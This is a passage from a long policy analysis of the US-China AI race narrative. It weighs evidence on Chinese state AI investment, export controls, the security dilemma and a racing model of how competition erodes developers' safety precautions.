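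Amodei and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. The rivalry can be used to argue for almost any policy, which helps explain why it is popular with lobbyists. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in several companies' filings on the government's AI Action Plan. In its filing, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them support from their own government and possibly from others.

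These sources show that companies use the story and stand to gain from it. It is harder to tell whether it won them particular favours. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million, in the years when their chief executives were warning about China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the Pentagon had other reasons to buy software, so the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings led to the contracts or the larger request.

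A company can also profit from a true claim, and government officials had their own reasons to worry about China. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that the comparison with the Cold War comes largely from officials and commentators who see AI as vital to national security. The chip controls cost Nvidia sales in China, so they are hard to explain as a favour to the industry as a whole.

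Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded RAND and Georgetown's CSET, which the article names among the institutions that shaped the Biden administration's strategy. Transformer discloses this in the article, and its criticism of its funder's other grantees is a modest reason to trust the article.

### The commission's evidence and the missile gap

The claim that critics could most easily challenge came from the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report and its 344 endnotes for support and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. The report described China's ambition to lead in AI but presented no evidence of a Chinese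 project to build AGI.

Lovely also found basic errors. The report referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. These mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the draft, but they are weak evidence about China. Lovely's check shows that the commission made its most dramatic recommendation without establishing that there was a race to win, which is a serious failing in a report meant to guide Congress. He did not claim to have proved that China wasn't racing.

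He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

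The comparison shows that people with access to secret information can be badly wrong about a rival. It is less useful for judging China's intentions, because intelligence agencies can't determine a government's plans for AGI by counting, as they can the size of a missile force. The Soviet Union caught up in land-based missiles by about 1970. The American build-up may have encouraged this, or Moscow may have wanted those missiles anyway. It is similarly unclear whether American actions are encouraging China to race for AGI or whether China would do so anyway.

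### How caution on one side alarms the other

Critics use the security dilemma to explain how a mistaken belief in a race could start a real one. Suppose the United States builds a model that finds weaknesses in American computer networks so that engineers can fix them. The same model can find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Beijing can't tell which use Washington intends, so it prepares for the worse one and builds a similar model. American officials then take the Chinese model as proof that China was racing all along, so they speed up their own work. Both governments end up less secure, even if each wanted only to protect itself.

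Part of this has already happened. China's Commerce Ministry reportedly met with technology companies last summer, partly out of fear that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese systems. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

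Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could make the dilemma worse than earlier weapons did. Governments can't count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and tests of what models can do are often wrong, so both sides might go into a crisis expecting to win. If AI can improve itself quickly, a government might also fear that a rival's small lead will soon become permanent. States with that fear have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival while they still could.

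But Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt this would happen with AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power is unlikely to attack another's data centres over a threat it only half believes in. They think the risk would be much greater if one side could see that the other's AI was already improving itself rapidly.

The dilemma explains a race only if both states mainly want safety. If Beijing wants to dominate the technology whatever Washington does, American restraint would only help it. Beijing faces the same uncertainty about Washington's aims. The American AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and a Chinese official would probably not read that as a defensive aim.

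### What a small lead can buy

Racing could also make the technology more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition pushes developers to take fewer precautions. In the simplest version of the model, two teams compete, and each knows its own ability and its rival's.

Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

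Now suppose that the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by *d* and that the leader chooses safety level *s*. The follower has two options:

1. It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
2. It can try to win by taking more risk. To make up for its lower ability, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then succeeds with about that probability, so this option is worth almost *s* − *d*.

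The second option is better for the follower if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. If the leader's safety level is above *d*/*e*, the follower will undercut it, and the leader will have to take more risk to stay ahead. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for teams that know each other's abilities.

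With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can be sure of winning the race only if it keeps its safety level at or below 0.2, so there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win the race with a level just under 0.3, and it would rather take an almost 30 percent chance of success than see its rival succeed.

If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster drops to 60 percent. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the follower. Undercutting would be worth slightly less, so the follower has no reason to try it.

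| Lead *d* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure a lead or enmity numerically. *d*/*e* is also the best case for the leader. A follower that expects to lose anyway gives up nothing by dropping all its precautions, and the leader could then keep a safety level of at most *d* without risking defeat, however low the enmity.

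### Support for both sides

According to this result, doubling the lead makes the leader safer by the same amount as halving the enmity. Aschenbrenner and Amodei can therefore cite it to support security and chip controls, which are meant to lengthen the American lead, and their critics can cite it to support building trust with China.

The number of teams matters too. If each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, all the teams know each other's abilities, and enmity is 1, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives an average chance of disaster of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. This supports Aschenbrenner's plan to combine the American laboratories, although two national projects might be more hostile to each other than a group of companies would be.

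Information also increases the danger. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, because a team that can't see a rival close behind has less reason to cut corners. So public rankings of models could add to the pressure. But secrecy could too, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it makes trust harder to build.

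In the model, the lead and enmity are separate, but much of the dispute is about whether they are separate in practice. Critics think that measures to extend the American lead also make China more hostile. Extending the lead raises the leader's safety level only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. If enmity rose only to 0.6, the safety level would rise to 0.5.

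The model also assumes that the teams can't negotiate, spy on each other or sabotage each other's work, that their abilities never change, and that both are equally hostile. Nor can they decline to race. States have that choice in a RAND model, where they decide whether to accelerate by weighing the benefits of being first against the risks. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once a market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

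*Racing to the Precipice* also caps enmity at 1, the point where a rival's victory seems as bad as a disaster. Some governments might go further and prefer the disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this that recalls the Cold War phrase "better dead than Red". The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* warns that Washington and Beijing may already be close to that point, with each more afraid of the other getting AGI first than of the technology itself.

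In the model, the leader uses its whole lead to work on safety because it wants to avoid a disaster. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to do something similar, and then to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would neither attack before the United States reached superintelligence nor refuse its terms afterwards. They also doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about safety to use a lead this way.

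### Why others see a real race

Many people who favour competing with China accept that companies exaggerate but still think the race is real. They point out that American alarm in 2017 came after the State Council set its 2030 goal. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China's rise in AI as a broad national effort involving state-backed industrial policy, leading companies and a large scientific workforce. In *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, Mark Kennedy (2025) blames China for speeding up the split between the two countries' technologies by legally compelling firms to share data with the state and by fusing civilian and military technology.

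Chinese leaders use competitive language as well. Xi Jinping has called on the country's scientists to seize the "commanding heights" of technological competition, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says China will explore paths to general artificial intelligence. This language is good evidence that Americans didn't invent the rivalry, but it doesn't show that Beijing is racing to AGI, because a country could also seek the commanding heights by leading in robots or factory software.

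Supporters of competition also argue that keeping quiet would achieve little, because Chinese engineers can learn what a model can do by reading test results and, in many cases, using the model themselves. JPMorganChase, writing after the release of Mythos, argues that such models could widen the gap in cyber power overnight and that China will develop comparable technology. On this view, a model that can break into banks and power companies would alarm Beijing however American executives described it.

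This is the best of their arguments, at least for cyberattacks, where the danger is visible. But Beijing's response may also depend on what it thinks Washington plans to do. China could react to Mythos by repairing its own networks, or by trying to build a superintelligence before the United States does. Talk of permanent dominance makes the second response look more sensible. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of them could do more harm than the original threat.

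### From American words to Chinese conduct

The last step in the critics' argument, that the story changes what China does, is still mostly an inference. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the idea takes hold. A year earlier, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the rhetoric had moved towards a race but that they did not think one was under way. If they were right, years of American talk about a race had not yet produced one with China.

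The most direct evidence in Transformer's investigation is an anecdote. Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This suggests that American rhetoric could affect Chinese policy by weakening the people who favour caution. But it is one person's remark, and it doesn't show that any Chinese official changed a decision.

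China's responses to American actions are easier to see than its responses to American rhetoric. After Washington restricted chip exports, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. China would have had to adapt to those restrictions even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. To show that the rhetoric also matters, critics would need to find changes in Chinese policy or spending that followed American statements and that the chip controls don't explain.

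## Whether American statements speed up Chinese state investment

Statements by American lab leaders speed up Chinese state investment if they lead Beijing to commit more money to AI, or to commit it sooner, than it otherwise would have. A fund set up after a speech is weak evidence of this, because Beijing could have had several other reasons to create it.

American models themselves may have alarmed Beijing. Chinese officials who watch a program beat a Go champion, or learn that a model can break into computer networks, can judge the importance of AI for themselves. American restrictions on advanced chips also give China a reason to fund its own. And China's leaders have domestic aims, such as economic growth, care for an ageing population and tighter control of society. The claim that lab leaders' statements speed up Chinese state investment holds only if those statements add to the effect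 of these other causes.

Evidence that American statements in particular had sped up Chinese state investment could include a Chinese official or planning document citing them as a reason to spend, a fund whose planning began soon after a statement, or spending on something Beijing otherwise had little reason to buy. New chip factories and hospital software are weaker evidence, because the factories are a natural response to chip controls and the software serves domestic aims. A huge programme to train a single frontier model would be a better sign that talk of a race to AGI had frightened Beijing.

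Chinese leaders publish little about how they reach decisions, so the lack of a citation to an American statement is only weak evidence that the statement didn't speed up investment. Timing alone is also weak evidence of a link, because American launches, essays and export rules now come every few months, and almost any Chinese fund will be announced soon after one of them.

### What Beijing has committed

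Wang traces most of the relevant state funds in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The table adds the 2017 plan, the 2026 computing programme and the state's stake in DeepSeek.

| Date | Commitment | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First national chip fund | 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Billions of dollars, by press accounts | Research and industry, with targets to 2030 |
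| 2019 | Second chip fund | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | Chips |
| 2024 | Third chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Young companies, from computing to robots |
| Within a year of that | National venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Chips, quantum technology, biopharma, AI and others |
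| June 2026 | Draft data centre plan, unconfirmed | About 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years | Linked computing hubs |
| June 2026 | AI fund's stake in DeepSeek | About 980 million yuan (roughly $150 million) | A frontier developer |
| July 2026 | Official forecast for computing networks | 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) over 2026–2030 | Data centres and the links between them |

These sums can't be added together, because some overlap and not all of the money comes from the state. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft plan to fund most of the data centres with government bonds and state funds. Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, noted that no agency had confirmed the plan. The official forecast in July was twice as large, but Xinhua's *China's computing power networks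 to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the planning agency expected companies to supply most of the money, so the total is not a state commitment, even though a state agency announced it.

Some of the growth in state funding also replaced private money. Wang finds that foreign investors' share of the value of Chinese venture capital deals fell from 54.8 percent in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, as tensions rose and Washington moved to restrict American investment. Beijing's 2021 crackdown on technology companies made it harder for private investors to raise money and sell their stakes. By 2024, state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new contributions to venture funds. The state was partly filling a gap that regulators in both countries had created, so a rise in its share is not in itself evidence of a response to American AI.

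The state fund's investment in DeepSeek did go ahead, but it was small. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that the fund considered leading the round before scaling down its plans. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports, based on the company register, that it acquired about 0.28 percent of the company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested about 20 times as much as the fund.

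The fund did get unusual terms. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, citing Reuters, reports that the fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights and avoid a five-year ban on selling. Beijing may have cared more about access to the company than about financing it, though a 0.28 percent stake carries few votes. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reports that by October the fund had disclosed two other direct investments. It invested in Moonshot, and it bought about 1.14 percent of the Chinese business of Kling AI, a video-generation company, for 1.4 billion yuan.

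American companies spend far more on AI than any of these Chinese state investments. Bloomberg compares the draft plan with the $725 billion that leading American companies had set aside for AI in 2026 alone. Spread evenly over five years, the plan is $59 billion a year, or about 8 percent of the American total. The $8.2 billion AI fund equals about four days of that American spending. The gap has probably grown since, as Fortune reported in July that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion this year.

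Private companies also do much of the spending in China. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) put investment by firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance in the tens of billions of dollars, on top of state support. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that Chinese AI investment rose 103 percent on 2025. Radar Digital is a little-known site, so its figures may be unreliable, but even $139 billion would be less than a fifth of the American total.

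### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

The best-known story of an American shock is about AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. It beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. On July 20, 2017, China's State Council published the AI plan that set its 2030 goal. The investor Kai-Fu Lee calls the Ke Jie match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. Two professors who advised Beijing on AI said the AlphaGo games had spurred politicians to invest, according to an article carried by the think tank CNAS (2017).

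The Ke Jie match came too late to have started the plan. A New York Times report from the same month, excerpted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, described a multibillion-dollar programme Beijing was already preparing. Officials could hardly have written a plan covering most of the government in the eight weeks after the match, though the match may have helped win support for the programme.

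Another theory traces the Chinese plan to the Obama White House, which published a 58-page report on AI about nine months earlier, according to Axios (2017). The essay *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) found the two governments' recommendations "strikingly similar", down to specific policy details. Both governments wanted long-term research funding, cooperation with companies, more trained experts and work on AI's risks.

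But the Chinese work had begun before the report. An expert committee for the plan first met on September 1, 2016, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). The Science Ministry had already asked the Chinese Academy of Engineering for a strategy to lead in AI by 2030. The drafters may well have borrowed from Washington later. A 2018 lecture to China's legislature, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, mentioned the American strategy, but alongside those of Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia.

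That leaves the Lee Sedol match, which took place less than six months before the committee met. The timing fits well, but a rival account begins earlier. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Xi Jinping spoke to China's science and engineering academies about intelligent robots in June 2014, 21 months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He wanted China to make them as well as buy them. Pan Yunhe, a vice-president of the engineering academy, then formed a team to plan a long-term strategy.

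Pan's later paper, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), based its proposals on China's social needs and the information available in a modernising country. According to Enikos, some passages of the 2017 plan use almost the same wording as his work. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* notes that the Science Ministry put Pan in charge of its AI advisory committee that November. These links are stronger evidence of Pan's influence on the plan than a resemblance to an American report is of American influence.

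The account of the 2014 team comes from Gong Ke, who heads an institute under Pan's academy and might prefer a story in which Chinese scientists had the idea first. A team can also work for years without much money, and AlphaGo may have led politicians to fund proposals they would otherwise have set aside.

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan when it appeared, saw plenty of domestic reasons for it in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*: rising health costs, crowded cities and a Science Ministry that was losing influence and wanted a large programme to run. They compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus, far less focused than the American project to land on the Moon. They thought the plan was also about international competition, since Chinese leaders saw AI as central to it.

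AlphaGo probably made Beijing's plan more urgent or better funded, but is unlikely to have been its origin. Either way, the case is evidence about the effect of a demonstration rather than a statement, because DeepMind didn't need to say anything about China for its program to impress Chinese officials. Sam Altman's warnings that year about a Chinese AGI project were private, so they can't explain the plan.

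### ChatGPT and the chip controls

In October 2022 Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, less than eight weeks later. Anything Beijing did in the following years could be a response to either event.

ChatGPT surprised China's technology community. According to Enikos, Chinese researchers had put less effort into large language models than Americans had, and commentators who had praised China's lead in AI began to ask why this breakthrough had come from elsewhere. ChatGPT fits the timing and subject of the Politburo's April 2023 call for general or general-purpose AI, while a chip shortage alone wouldn't explain officials' interest in more general models. This is good evidence that a demonstration changed what Chinese leaders paid attention to.

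The link to state investment is weaker. Wang connects China's second national chip fund, set up in 2019, to AlphaGo, and the third, set up in 2024, to ChatGPT. But the funds have come every five years since the first in 2014, before AlphaGo or ChatGPT existed. The 2019 fund also came more than three years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. American controls on chipmaking equipment, which RAND dates to 2018, are a more natural explanation for it.

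The size of the third fund gives a rough estimate of how much the events of 2022 added. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. It was 344 billion, which is 44 billion yuan (roughly $6 billion) more. This estimate is crude because it relies on only three funds, and it would be too low if the 2018 controls had already enlarged the second. It also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the chip controls. Still, it suggests that most of the 344 billion yuan might have been committed anyway.

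The AI fund of January 2025 came days after the United States tightened its chip rules again, and Wang argues that American attempts to curb the industry accelerated Chinese spending. But two ministries are unlikely to have designed and financed a 60 billion yuan fund in a few days. The new rules may have affected when they announced it, and they could have decided to create it in response to more than two years of earlier controls.

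The evidence that the controls changed what Beijing buys is stronger. RAND finds that they pushed Chinese AI policy towards self-reliance, and cites Xi's call in April 2025 for an "autonomously controllable" system of hardware and software. Under the draft data centre plan that Bloomberg describes, domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of technology such as AI chips. The state also funds Chinese software that could replace Nvidia's. These purchases would make little sense if Beijing could count on buying the best American products.

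Chinese officials also mention the restrictions when they explain their policies. In a September 2026 article, partly translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, complained of countries that use blacklists and technology controls to hold others back. He did not announce a budget, but he did refer to the restrictions, and similar references to lab leaders' essays are missing.

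China would probably have wanted its own chip industry even without the export controls, as its 2014 chip investment fund shows. The controls made that aim more urgent and gave its supporters in Beijing a much better argument.

### The race essays of 2024

The American writing most likely to alarm Beijing appeared in 2024. Aschenbrenner's essays came out in June, Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" in October, and the USCC's proposal for a Manhattan Project in November. The new Chinese AI fund followed two months after the commission's report. A critic could reasonably say that this timing is consistent with a Chinese response.

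However, neither Wang nor RAND attributes the fund to these writings. The fund's design doesn't suggest a response to them either. Beijing spread it across the AI supply chain, from data and computing to robots and self-driving cars. The later 100 billion yuan fund was even broader, with more than 25 deals in areas that include chips, quantum technology and biopharma. If these writings had convinced Beijing that superintelligence would decide the next war, it would probably have concentrated the money in fewer projects.

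China's own progress explains some of the later pledges better than American statements do. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and within weeks Xi met its founder and other business leaders and told them to "serve the country", according to Enikos. The government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars in further funding that year. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's rise strengthened Beijing's belief that better software and coordinated use could produce results despite the American controls.

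Beijing may already have believed most of what was in the essays. CNAS (2019) reported five years earlier that Xi and other Chinese leaders considered a leading position in AI critical to future military and economic competition. An American who repeats this can confirm a Chinese official's view of the United States, but that official may already have been asking for state investment in AI.

### Fear of Mythos

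Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 is a harder case, because it frightened Chinese officials and some have said so. Reuters, in The Straits Times, cited two people familiar with government meetings in the summer who said authorities were deeply worried about Mythos's ability to exploit software weaknesses. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said China needed its own Mythos. His company sells cybersecurity to government offices, so he would benefit if they agreed.

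By August the worry had reached preparations for a summit between Xi and Trump. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that officials saw models like Mythos as possible weapons and asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. In September Chen, the minister in charge of state security, cited the risks that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber posed to China's critical infrastructure as a reason for much stronger AI security, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*.

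Mythos also shows why statements and demonstrations can be hard to tell apart. Chinese officials couldn't use the model freely, so at first they had to rely largely on what Anthropic and others said it could do. If Anthropic had kept quiet, Beijing would probably have started worrying later. But the claims were about finding and exploiting software weaknesses, which gave officials a specific danger to prepare for, unlike a general argument that democracies must win a race.

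New state money that resulted from Mythos is much harder to find. The strongest candidate is the national computing network. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) says a top-level decision formalised the network in April, the same month as the announcement. Bloomberg reported the $295 billion draft two months later.

Both have earlier origins. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March already included the idea of a nationwide network, and RAND had described work on one in June 2025. China's AI computing capacity also rose 177 percent in the year to June 2026, which required data centres that companies had begun to build well before Mythos. The planning agency presents the network as one of six infrastructure programmes, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. Its stated aims include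 raising domestic demand and stabilising growth, which can explain the investment without any fear of an American model.

In February 2026, two months before Mythos, Xi told researchers and business leaders at a Beijing technology park that China should use its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, Enikos reports. That remark is better evidence of ambition than anything in the computing programme's infrastructure budget, but it could not have been a reaction to Mythos.

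The clearest responses concerned control and defence. The summer meetings were about controls on Chinese models and start-ups. The Business Times reports that Beijing was also considering sanctions or blacklists for American AI companies in case Washington acted first. Meanwhile, the state fund bought its small stake in DeepSeek. The available reports don't explain why the fund scaled down its investment, though Liang's wish to keep control could be the reason. Even so, one might expect a government in a panic about Mythos to have put more than $150 million into its most famous AI company.

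A few months may be too short for a change in state spending to show. China's government normally presents its annual budget in March, so the 2027 budget will be the first regular one since Mythos appeared. A large new programme for offensive cyber models or automated research would be some evidence that state investment is speeding up, although the military parts might never appear in public documents.

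### The calls to slow down

On September 12, Amodei called for American companies to pace frontier development and for outside evaluators to work inside them. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. If statements about a race make Beijing spend faster, statements about slowing down might make it spend more slowly.

Chinese state media treated the proposal as another move in the competition. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial calling the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman criticised fearmongering and confrontation. All three responses came within two days of Amodei's essay.

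Part of the explanation is that many people in China don't share the fear behind the proposal. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting internet access and detaining those responsible. Chinese regulators do take loss of control seriously, and NDTV notes that an official framework described the danger in 2024. But they trust the state to handle it and have little reason to accept an American company's terms.

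ChinaTalk adds that political analysts in Beijing tend to explain American executives' behaviour by looking at balance sheets and polls. Someone who thinks Amodei is protecting his revenue will give less weight to his predictions about AI. That should weaken the effect of his statements on state budgets, because officials will look for other evidence before spending billions. The analysts' habit can also make every statement seem hostile, even a call for restraint.

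Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, gave the clearest personal testimony in a blog post published the day after Amodei's essay. He wrote that he joined DeepSeek and stayed partly because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone. He compared Anthropic's possible control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The post spread widely, and ChinaTalk found the comments overwhelmingly supportive.

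Liu's anger at an American company clearly affects his work. ChinaTalk connects such anger with Amodei's attacks on the Chinese system, though Liu's main complaint was about a few companies controlling AI. If many engineers feel the same way, statements by American lab leaders could help Chinese laboratories recruit and keep talent without affecting public spending. But Liu was explaining his own career, and that doesn't show why a ministry would set up a fund.

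In October, soon after the September calls, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in its second round, with money from some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. But AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* shows that in July DeepSeek was already planning another round, with a target of up to 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), so the calls didn't start the fundraising. They could have helped to double it, but so could the rising cost of computing or investors' hopes for DeepSeek's planned stock market listing.

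China's stated plans changed little afterwards. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that in early December Wei Wei of the industry ministry promised support for high-end chips and algorithms, more AI in manufacturing, and use of the existing national fund to attract private money. These priorities were familiar, and there was no sign of a new emergency programme.

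### The chips Beijing didn't want

Washington has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, but Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that shipments had not begun, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese officials had shunned the chips. The H200 is about a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but still valuable to laboratories short of computing power. If Beijing were trying above all else to reach AGI before the United States, it would want every good chip it could get.

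Bloomberg reads this as growing confidence in domestic hardware. By May, nine types of Chinese AI chip had passed a security review that opened the way to wider use. Beijing may also fear that Washington could stop H200 sales again once Chinese laboratories depend on them. Both explanations fit a government that will accept slower progress now to become independent later, not one that thinks the race will end in a year or two.

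The refusal is therefore evidence against the idea that American talk of imminent AGI has persuaded Chinese decision-makers. It also supports the claim that restrictions have changed Chinese policy, because after being cut off once, China has good reason not to rely on Washington's permission again. China is still in a long race for self-sufficiency, but its pace depends more on factories and engineers than on American statements about AGI.

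Beijing also directs much of its effort to ordinary uses of AI. According to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), the state has set up more than 30 national bases where companies can test applications. The planning agency's priorities for the next few years include mining, work at heights and disaster response. Few of these projects would help China win a race to superintelligence. The claim that AI has reached over 80 percent of "key industries" is as hard to interpret as the AI Plus targets.

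Some officials think China is building too much. Radar Digital reports that a Communist Party publication warned in November about data centres without enough demand. If the party wanted to match American spending at any cost, it would have less reason to worry about idle servers.

Together, the public commitments suggest that the Chinese government wants a large and independent AI industry, with frontier models as one part of it. This evidence doesn't rule out a secret programme, and applications can help frontier developers by giving them customers and data. The state fund has also chosen three makers of large models for its disclosed direct investments.

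### Words, models and controls

The evidence that lab leaders' statements speed up Chinese state investment is weak. None of the commitments in the series has a known link to a particular statement, most have older or more convenient explanations, and Beijing has passed up chips that a government in a hurry would buy. Statements seem to affect how Chinese researchers and state media see American companies, which could make cooperation harder and help Chinese laboratories recruit. These effects are not evidence that statements speed up state investment.

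The case that demonstrations of AI capabilities influence the Chinese state is moderately strong. AlphaGo helped make AI a political priority, ChatGPT drew attention to general models, and Mythos led senior officials to ask for better defences. The effect on what officials discuss is clearer than the effect on how much they spend.

The strongest evidence that American actions affect Chinese state investment comes from export controls. Chinese leaders openly complain about the controls, and the state funds substitutes for the products they block. The controls' effect on what China funds is clearer than their effect on how much it spends, because China was already investing in chips before Washington restricted them, and no one can say exactly how much of the later increase the controls caused.

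Statements may still affect Chinese spending indirectly if they help bring about export controls. Amodei's calls for tighter limits on chip sales may have had this effect if Washington listened to them. His influence is hard to measure, because the October 2022 controls came before ChatGPT and before the essays that made him prominent in this debate, and officials had their own reasons to restrict China. But a lab leader who persuades Washington to block a chip probably affects Chinese state spending more than one who only predicts who will win.

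## Whether chip controls have preserved an American lead

Washington introduced its chip controls to keep China behind, though they have also helped push China to buy Chinese hardware. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022). Four years later, the American lead in computing power is very large, while the lead in models is roughly half a year. The controls have probably added something to that half-year, but nobody can measure how much, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

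### From chipmaking tools to models

Foundries such as TSMC and its Chinese rival SMIC make processors with tools from ASML and other companies. Each processor then goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Data centres link thousands of these packages, and a developer who owns or rents enough of them can train a frontier model.

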